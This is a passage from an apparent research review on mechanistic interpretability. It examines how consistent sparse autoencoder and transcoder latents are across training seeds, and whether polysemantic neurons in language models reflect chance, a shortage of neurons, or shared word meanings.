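p̂_i = X_i / 95,

where X_i is the number of other SAEs with at least one decoder direction whose cosine similarity to latent i is 0.7 or more. A latent is stable if p̂_i is at least 0.95, which means that it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs. It is unstable if p̂_i is at most 0.05, or four SAEs. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% lay in between, and the average probability was about 0.75.

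The researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, and unstable ones dominated over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The SAE's training procedure and the shared data order therefore can't fully explain the stable latents in the trained model. Automatic descriptions did not reveal this difference, because latents from the random model could also get high description scores.

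### Why 30% and 52% are not comparable

The 30% is the share of features that two SAEs have in common, while the 52% is the share of latents that appear in almost every SAE. The 30% corresponds to the average reappearance probability, which is about 75%, so the gap between the two results is wider than the gap between 30% and 52%.

Much of the gap could arise because Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match as well as the decoders, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that in one set of small SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a match by the decoder rule, but fewer than 2% met the stricter one. The effect is probably smaller in the Pythia SAEs, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. The Gerasimov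 and Paulo studies also used different models, layers, dictionary sizes and amounts of training.

The 35% of latents found in only one of nine SAEs is not comparable with the 10% of latents that are unstable either. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.1 reappears too often to count as unstable, but it has a 43% chance of being absent from all eight other SAEs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a third measure, the average cosine similarity over all one-to-one feature pairs, which is about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had that similarity, but also if three quarters of the pairs had 0.95 and the rest 0.35, so it does not mean that the SAEs share 80% of their features.

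All these studies kept the order of the training data fixed across seeds. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but an SAE retrained with new starting weights and a new data order might agree less with the original.

### What the unstable latents do

In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Multiplying each frequency by the number of latents in that group suggests that, of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 38 are stable and only about 3 are unstable.

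According to automatically generated descriptions, unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable latents more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the latents matter by switching off random groups of them. Because unstable latents are less active, the researchers switched off four of them for every stable latent they switched off in a separate test. Four unstable latents are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, although they tend to activate less strongly. Removing the unstable latents still barely reduced the variance explained, while removing a quarter as many stable ones reduced it substantially.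 The result was similar when the researchers fed the SAE's output back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

Longer training does not eliminate unstable latents. Their share fell early in training and then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

A low reconstruction error is a poor sign that a dictionary has settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data (epochs), but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It ended at 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries.

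### Different directions in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents represent structure that every SAE captures, but along different directions in different SAEs. Suppose part of the activation varies within a plane. An SAE with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the point (1, 1) by activating both at strength 1. An SAE with latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same point by activating only the first, at strength 1.41. If both SAEs also have latents in the opposite directions, either set can reconstruct every point in the plane. The starting weights may then determine which set an SAE learns.

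They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions. The other 20 formed a block of rank 2, meaning they all lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, including 1.6 from the plane on average. When an input contains two features from the plane, the SAE receives only their sum, which many other pairs of directions could produce.

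TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly, and their latents reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly. However, the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

The 25% is too low for the simplest version of the explanation, in which each seed only rotates the latents within the plane. Directions within 46 degrees of a given latent cover a quarter of the plane. If another SAE had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, the probability that none fell in that quarter would be about 0.3%, so almost every latent would have a match. Many latents must therefore point well outside the plane or bunch together within it. Perhaps a few latents are enough to cover the plane, so the others can represent something different in each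 run. The experiment shows that features in a shared plane can cause instability, but not exactly how.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The researchers calculated the effective rank of the decoder directions, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over. It was roughly 450 to 500 for unstable latents and 620 for equally large sets of stable ones, out of a possible 768. The unstable latents thus spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

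That subspace is similar across seeds. The main dimensions of the unstable directions in one SAE also described the unstable directions in other SAEs well. A linear classifier given only a latent's decoder direction predicted fairly well whether the latent was unstable, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues say these results support one mechanism of instability but don't prove that it produces every unstable latent.

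If many directions in a small subspace can serve equally well, some stable latents might be accidental matches, because a crowded region would nearly always contain a direction within 46 degrees of any latent. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measuring crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They found that crowded latents were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seemed to leave more freedom to rotate.

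Most stable latents respond to the same inputs as their matches in other SAEs. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was higher in the most crowded regions. The test did not include unstable latents, so it does not show whether they are alternative descriptions of the same structure.

### Why an L1 penalty may help

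If the seed determines which of several equally good descriptions an SAE learns, a loss term that distinguishes between them should make SAEs more stable. An L1 penalty is one such term. In the example with the point (1, 1), it is 2λ for the first pair of latents and 1.41λ for the second. TopK does not distinguish between the pairs as long as the SAE can activate two latents. An L1 penalty singled out the neuron axes in the toy autoencoder in the same way.

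Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
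| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

With about the same number of active latents, the L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable latents, but the SAE explains less of the variance (0.833 compared with 0.892). Poorer reconstruction doesn't seem to fully account for the greater stability, because the L1 SAE with 91 active latents has far fewer unstable latents than the TopK SAE with 32, even though the two explain nearly the same variance. JumpReLU also improves stability without much loss of reconstruction. It explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active latents and has a third as many unstable ones.

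Allowing more active latents makes TopK SAEs less stable, perhaps because it leaves more ways to describe the same activation. Lim and colleagues found an extreme case on Pythia 70M, at a layer with 512 dimensions. The share of all latents that matched in each of the other two seeds fell from 64% with 64 active latents to 3% with 256. Most latents were dead in the SAEs with 256 active latents, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

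Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, the average similarity between latents and true features was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for L1. Their TopK SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and activated as many latents on each input as the input contained features, but nobody knows either number for a language model.

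The team also adapted a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique apart from the order and scaling of its directions. The theorem requires near-perfect reconstruction and data that cover a very large set of feature combinations. For M latents with k active, a sufficient number of examples is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from M. That is 940,800 for the artificial task and more than 10³⁶⁰ for the SAEs on GPT-2, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for large SAEs. Fewer examples can be enough, since the TopK SAEs succeeded on the artificial task with only 50,000.

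The disagreement extends to language models, where Song and colleagues also found TopK more consistent in the settings they chose. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention that differences in the number of dead latents may be one cause. A dead latent may stay near its random starting direction and so have no counterpart in another run, which lowers the score of the SAE type with more dead latents.

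### Artefacts or alternative descriptions?

The masking tests suggest that unstable latents are mostly unimportant by-products of training, as do their low frequencies and narrow descriptions. But unstable latents occupy a similar subspace in every run, which is evidence that at least some of them describe real structure. Artefacts of the starting weights should not occupy a similar subspace each time unless something in the data or the training procedure puts them there.

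An SAE may also have too few latents to represent all the rare features. SAEs trained from different seeds would then learn different selections of them, and an unstable latent could represent a real feature that the other SAEs did not learn. This would explain why some latents without counterparts are easy to interpret. Song and colleagues ran an artificial test with 80 latents for 800 features, and the average similarity between runs was only 0.60.

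Adding latents can make a dictionary more or less stable, whereas it should make it more stable if having too few latents were the main cause of instability. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% as the number of latents rose from 16,384 to 65,536. In layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the share rose from 6% to 47%. Too many latents can also cause instability, because different training runs can use the spare ones differently. Song and colleagues showed this with 160 latents for 80 features. The best-matching latents recovered the features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between whole dictionaries was 0.77.

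Unstable latents are probably a mixture of all three. An interpretable latent found in one SAE may not be one of the model's own units, but its absence from other SAEs does not show that it represents nothing. A more direct test would add up the contributions of all unstable latents on each input and compare the sums between seeds. If the latents are alternative descriptions of the same structure, the sums should agree even though the individual latents differ.

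### Remedies

Training several SAEs with different seeds lets researchers keep the latents that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions most likely to reappear. After brief training on about two million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly higher on probing and automatic description, and slightly lower on two editing measures.

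After the same brief training, an SAE built from the directions least likely to reappear did worse than one that started from random weights. This supports the view that many unstable directions are of little use. But training moved some of the stable SAE's latents towards less reproducible directions, so such directions can help reconstruction. Pooling requires training several SAEs and may discard rare but real features. A stricter test would build two dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and check how well they match.

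Another approach gives the latents an order. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Sophie Wang and colleagues in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. They report that it improves consistency. The order itself removes only harmless reordering, which matching already handles, but the reconstruction requirement can also select one description of a subspace. Any two perpendicular directions can describe a plane, but if activations vary more along one axis of it than the other, a latent that must reconstruct as well as possible alone should point along the axis with more variation. HierarchicalTopK uses a related idea, training the strongest few active latents to reconstruct well without the rest. It has fewer than a third as many unstable latents as ordinary TopK but explains slightly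 less variance.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, tie the dictionary to the data. The k-means algorithm groups the activations into clusters, and each decoder direction must stay within a limited distance of a weighted average of the cluster centres. Fel and colleagues reported more stable dictionaries, but their runs all started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

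Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the shared start from that of the constraint. They measured the distance between two runs as one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching:

| SAE | Distance, Pythia 160M | Variance explained, Pythia 160M | Distance, DINOv2 (vision model) | Variance explained, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 | 0.433 | 0.573 |
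| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed best, so the similarity between dictionaries did not come from the constraint. In a separate test, both types began from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the distance, this time measured to each latent's nearest neighbour, had fallen to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones. A shared start makes results easier to repeat, as reusing a seed does, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that training has found the model's features.

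In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung instead require the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1. When only one latent's decoder vector is added to the activation, its encoder then detects exactly the amount added. Their aligned SAEs were more similar across seeds than standard ones throughout training, reconstructed better, and had almost no dead latents. Some of the gain in similarity may come from having fewer dead latents, since these are unlikely to have counterparts in SAEs trained from other seeds. The measure was again an average similarity, so it does not show how many more latents the SAEs shared.

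When Jedryszek and Crook added a small L2 penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs, the percentage of live latents that met the strict rule for both encoder and decoder rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose much less steeply than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar features.

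A researcher with only one SAE can still estimate which latents are likely to be stable. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run, including crowding, average activation and how much the reconstruction error rises without the latent. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. A classifier trained on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics to that model, which raised its score to 77%.

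## Does chance assignment explain mixed neurons in real language models?

Chance may explain some mixed neurons in language models, but probably not most. In the toy autoencoder, features share neurons by chance because the layer has a privileged basis, the loss favours sparse activations and the features rarely occur together. Language models have a privileged basis in their MLP layers, but it is less clear whether they meet the other two conditions.

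### How ordinary training compares

The nonlinear function in each MLP block treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, even without an L1 penalty. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, may do so too. It scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so rotating a layer would change how it trains. The choice of nonlinearity also matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment in which a new activation function raised the share of MLP neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. The change may have made other features harder to find.

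Ordinary training has no L1 penalty on activations. It usually includes weight decay, but in the toy autoencoder an L2 penalty on the weights does not concentrate a feature on one neuron. Weight decay might do so in a real MLP layer, because most recent language models use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is σ(g)u, where σ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. When g is large and positive, the activation is roughly gu.

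For one feature and one output, the neuron's contribution is then about the product of three weights, two incoming and one outgoing. For a given contribution c, the sum of their squares is smallest when all three are equal, at 3c^(2/3). One neuron that contributes 1 therefore has a penalty of 3, while two neurons that contribute 1/2 each have a total penalty of 3.78. With ReLU neurons, which multiply only two weights, the penalty is 2 either way. This calculation leaves out interference and the details of the optimiser, so it shows only that weight decay could supply some of the missing pressure to concentrate a feature in one neuron.

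Trained models can do without many of their activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models and found that dense models need a larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models may use more features per token or spread each feature over more neurons, and this measurement cannot distinguish the two.

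Features in language models also occur together many times during training. As a rough estimate, in an SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at once, the average latent is active on 0.4% of tokens. Two independent features that common would occur together on about 0.0015% of tokens, or 15 million times in a trillion tokens of training text. If sharing a neuron raises the loss even slightly, there are many opportunities during training to separate the features.

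### Neurons across seeds

If chance sharing were the only thing preventing each feature from having its own neuron, many neurons should reappear when a model is retrained from a new seed. In the toy layer with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 128 neurons represent a single feature. A second seed would again give about half of those features their own neuron, so about 64 neurons, a quarter of the layer, would have an exact counterpart. Many more would have a partial counterpart. For example, if features are independent, equally strong and equally common, the activations of a neuron representing features 1 and 2 and a neuron representing features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5 in magnitude.

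Early results for language models were far lower. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text to compare models trained from five random seeds. Depending on the model, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. They also tended to have negative biases and activate rarely, like the monosemantic neurons that Jermyn and colleagues produced in toy models.

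So either most GPT-2 neurons mix features much more heavily than the toy neurons do, or different seeds produce different features. Heavy mixing could happen because the model has fewer neurons than features, or because features do not line up with individual neurons. The GPT-2 models are also small and old, and they lack gated neurons.

### Evidence for cleaner neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers have misread most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, leaving 2–4% that nobody yet understands. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had studied an older model and found only about 1.7% of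 its neurons interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

Cammarata's main explanation for the remaining mixed neurons is that they come to detect additional, related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated features. Chance may well determine which neuron first detects "iy", but under this explanation the later additions depend on what the neuron already detects.

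*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports a similar explanation for a famous vision-model neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

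A more specific problem is that someone has to judge whether two jobs are related, and people can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on these judgments and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A useful control would be to show the same judges random pairs of jobs and count how many they call related.

Tigges and colleagues relied less on such judgements. They traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, then grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", so even this combination may not be random.

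Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that tracing how a model produces an output gives circuits as sparse with MLP neurons as with SAE latents. This helps explain the renewed interest in neurons. But a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron only needs to play the right role on the input being studied.

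Researchers can also look at what a neuron adds to the model instead of what activates it. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Suppose a neuron responded positively to both dogs and French text and had a separate use for each. Its fixed vector would have to serve both uses, so it would add something about French whenever the text mentioned a dog. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

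Some neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs have a consistent output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the name "John".

### Why the sign matters

These results are good evidence against unrelated features sharing a neuron with the same sign. However, features in the toy autoencoder share neurons with opposite signs.

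A ReLU on the hidden neurons removes this possibility. GELU, the function in GPT-2's neurons, nearly removes it too, since its output never falls below about −0.17. A gated neuron restores it, because u can be negative while the gate is open. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a strongly active gated neuron responds to two directions in its input. The direction is the sum of the weight vectors for u and g when the activation is positive, and their difference when it is negative. The two directions are roughly perpendicular.

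For example, let u be the first coordinate of the input and g the second. With SiLU, a common choice for σ, the input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 8.6, and (−3, 3) gives about −8.6. These inputs are perpendicular, so they could represent two unrelated features.

The neuron still has opposite effects for the two features, so if its positive activation makes the word "bark" more likely, its negative activation makes "bark" less likely. This does almost no harm if the feature that causes the negative activation occurs only in text where "bark" was already very unlikely. Similarly, the ReLU at the toy autoencoder's output removes unwanted negative values.

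Checking each pole separately misses this kind of sharing. In the toy layer with 256 neurons, about 64 neurons represent two unrelated features, but no pole represents more than one, so an audit like Cammarata's would find no mixed poles. Shone and Dunlap's result does not rule out such sharing either, because a neuron with one feature on each pole never adds both concepts at once. A better test would compare the two poles of each neuron and count how often they represent unrelated features.

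Some neurons, such as the "John" neuron, whose gate opens only for negative activations, have only one usable sign. But in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons that matched any transcoder latents typically matched two, usually one for each sign. If both signs of most neurons carry useful features, the layer has few spare neurons, so most features have to share one. The shortage of neurons would then explain why features share, although chance may still decide which ones share with each other.

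### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were active more than ten times as often as other latents, so in late layers they made up nearly half of the active latents but far less of the dictionary. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model, and their share of activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. Larger models have more neurons for a transcoder of fixed width to copy, which helps explain the rise in dictionary share.

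The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in the seed for their starting weights, using layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted shared latents by the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used for SAEs, which requires both the encoder and the decoder to match. Their counts give these percentages:

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared latents | Neuron-like latents that are shared | Other latents that are shared |
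|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Multiplying the number of latents by about 30 only slightly more than doubled the number of shared ones, to 22,000 in the largest transcoder. This is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 counting each sign separately. The match is partly a coincidence, because fewer than half of these shared latents were neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found many shared latents that were not neuron-like in JumpReLU transcoders, and did not investigate what they represent.

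The neuron-like latents also account for most of what the transcoder gets right about how the layer works. The researchers compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output, with the MLP block's. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and for the neuron-like latents alone, but only 0.05 for the other latents.

This is strong evidence that neurons are real units of the layer's computation, but not that they are monosemantic, because a transcoder could copy a neuron that represents two unrelated features just as reliably. Both transcoders in each pair learned from the same trained copy of Gemma, so the neurons were the same in both runs. Testing whether chance shaped those neurons would require training Gemma itself again.

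### Where neurons still mix features

Neurons are least mixed when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well an evaluator could tell the inputs that activate one unit from those that activate another. On the strongest activations, the evaluator did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents. On samples from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons, whose inputs formed several coherent clusters. Neuron-like latents are active only about a third as often as the neurons they copy, so they leave out many of the neurons' weaker activations.

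Weak activations may matter little, since Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But each shared feature in the toy autoencoder has a large weight on its neuron, so this kind of chance sharing should also be visible in the strongest activations.

In Gemma 3 4B, the share of transcoder activations that were neuron-like rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% by the middle of the model. One explanation Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest is that early neurons are more polysemantic.

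Neurons are worst at representing very specific concepts. The researchers tested 1,500 bigrams, two-word phrases such as "ice cream". For each one, they picked the most informative unit and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. Transcoder latents passed this test for 75.6% of the bigrams, and neurons passed for almost none. The neurons' activations still distinguished text with the phrase from text without it, scoring 0.988 out of 1, so a high classification score doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents the phrase.

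These results fit a shortage of neurons better than chance assignment. Languages have far more common phrases than a layer has neurons, so most phrases can't have their own neuron. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons passed the test for 20.1% of bigrams. The researchers also found that Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, each feature needs only one neuron, even if it shares that neuron with other features.

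In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues instead that language models use superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. As further evidence, she points out that VPD, a method for breaking a network's weights into separate parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If she is right, scarcity doesn't explain mixed MLP neurons, and some neurons may even be spare, as in the toy model. But VPD may miss rare features or combine several features into one part.

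### Shared words

Some neurons appear polysemantic because they respond to a word with several meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied 407 such words in nine models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared MLP activations for the same word with different meanings, such as a river bank and a financial bank, and for different words with the same meaning. Activations were consistently more similar for the same word than for the same meaning. In the largest model, average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

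In a dataset of ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that made a neuron look polysemantic contained the same word. This figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. Correcting a standard polysemanticity score for this shared-word effect in GPT-2 meant that about 10% of the neurons it had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic. The correction covered only a small set of neurons for each word, so it probably misses some cases.

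Different meanings of a word like "bank" start out with the same representation, so they should tend to share neurons in every training run. This can explain a neuron that responds to more than one meaning without chance or a shortage of neurons. Adding units may not separate the meanings, since sparse autoencoders with 128,000 latents mixed word meanings about as often as those with 32,000.

### Telling chance from scarcity

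Each cause predicts a different response to changes in the network:

| Cause of sharing | Widen the layer, same features | Train with new seeds | Split a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Sharing falls gradually | Different features share | Features can separate, with little change in loss |
| Scarcity | Sharing ends once there are enough neurons | Often different, unless features are correlated | Loss falls because the extra neuron is useful |
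| Same word or related meaning | Sharing persists or the neuron divides into finer concepts | The same features share | The copies stay similar or divide into finer concepts |

The effect of widening a layer is hard to interpret in a real language model because a wider model may also learn more features. In the toy model, the expected share of neurons with two features is about (n/m)²/4, where n is the number of features and m is the number of neurons, so the share stays the same if both double. A small language model trained on artificial text with a fixed set of known features would avoid this problem.

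Researchers have compared models of different sizes, but not with the number of features held constant. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early vision model, across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. This fits the third row of the table better than the other two, though the evidence comes from one vision model and depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as related. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Architectural improvements raised the share to 99–100% without adding neurons or changing the data, so a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main problem there.

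Training with new seeds tests whether the combinations of features are arbitrary. In a layer of 10,240 gated neurons, two features placed at random have a 1 in 20,480 chance of sharing a neuron with opposite signs. If the same two features share a neuron in several runs, the training data almost certainly make that combination more likely. If their partners change, chance and scarcity both remain possible explanations, so this test works best when combined with widening the layer. Gurnee and colleagues ran part of this test, but they compared the activations of whole neurons and did not track which features shared one. Tracking them would require a list of features that researchers can identify in every model, such as particular names or phrases.

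Splitting a neuron comes closest to a direct test. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a neuron and adding noise to both copies, but in the toy autoencoder this should separate a pair of features only about half the time. Gated neurons allow a cleaner split, in which one copy keeps only the positive activations and the other only the negative ones. Together, the copies initially produce exactly the same output as the original neuron, so any later fall in the loss comes from training them separately. An experimenter could compare that fall with the effect of adding an ordinary new neuron.

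The language-model studies above did not split neurons and continue training. The closest experiment is the earlier one on small Boolean networks, where even random splits raised accuracy. Those networks had no spare neurons, so the result shows that splitting can reduce harmful sharing, but not whether language models have harmless sharing.

Language models with sparse weights would be well suited to these tests, because their training limits the number of nonzero weights and ordinary training does not. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers while keeping almost all of the weights at zero. On simple tasks with Python code, the parts of the network needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Sparser weights made the models less capable, but increasing model size improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

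With so few connections, each neuron can combine only a few inputs, which should make its role easier to read. But a neuron could still combine two unrelated inputs if both happened to gain an early advantage at that neuron. Training such models at several widths and with several seeds, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, would show whether unrelated features still share neurons when other neurons are idle.
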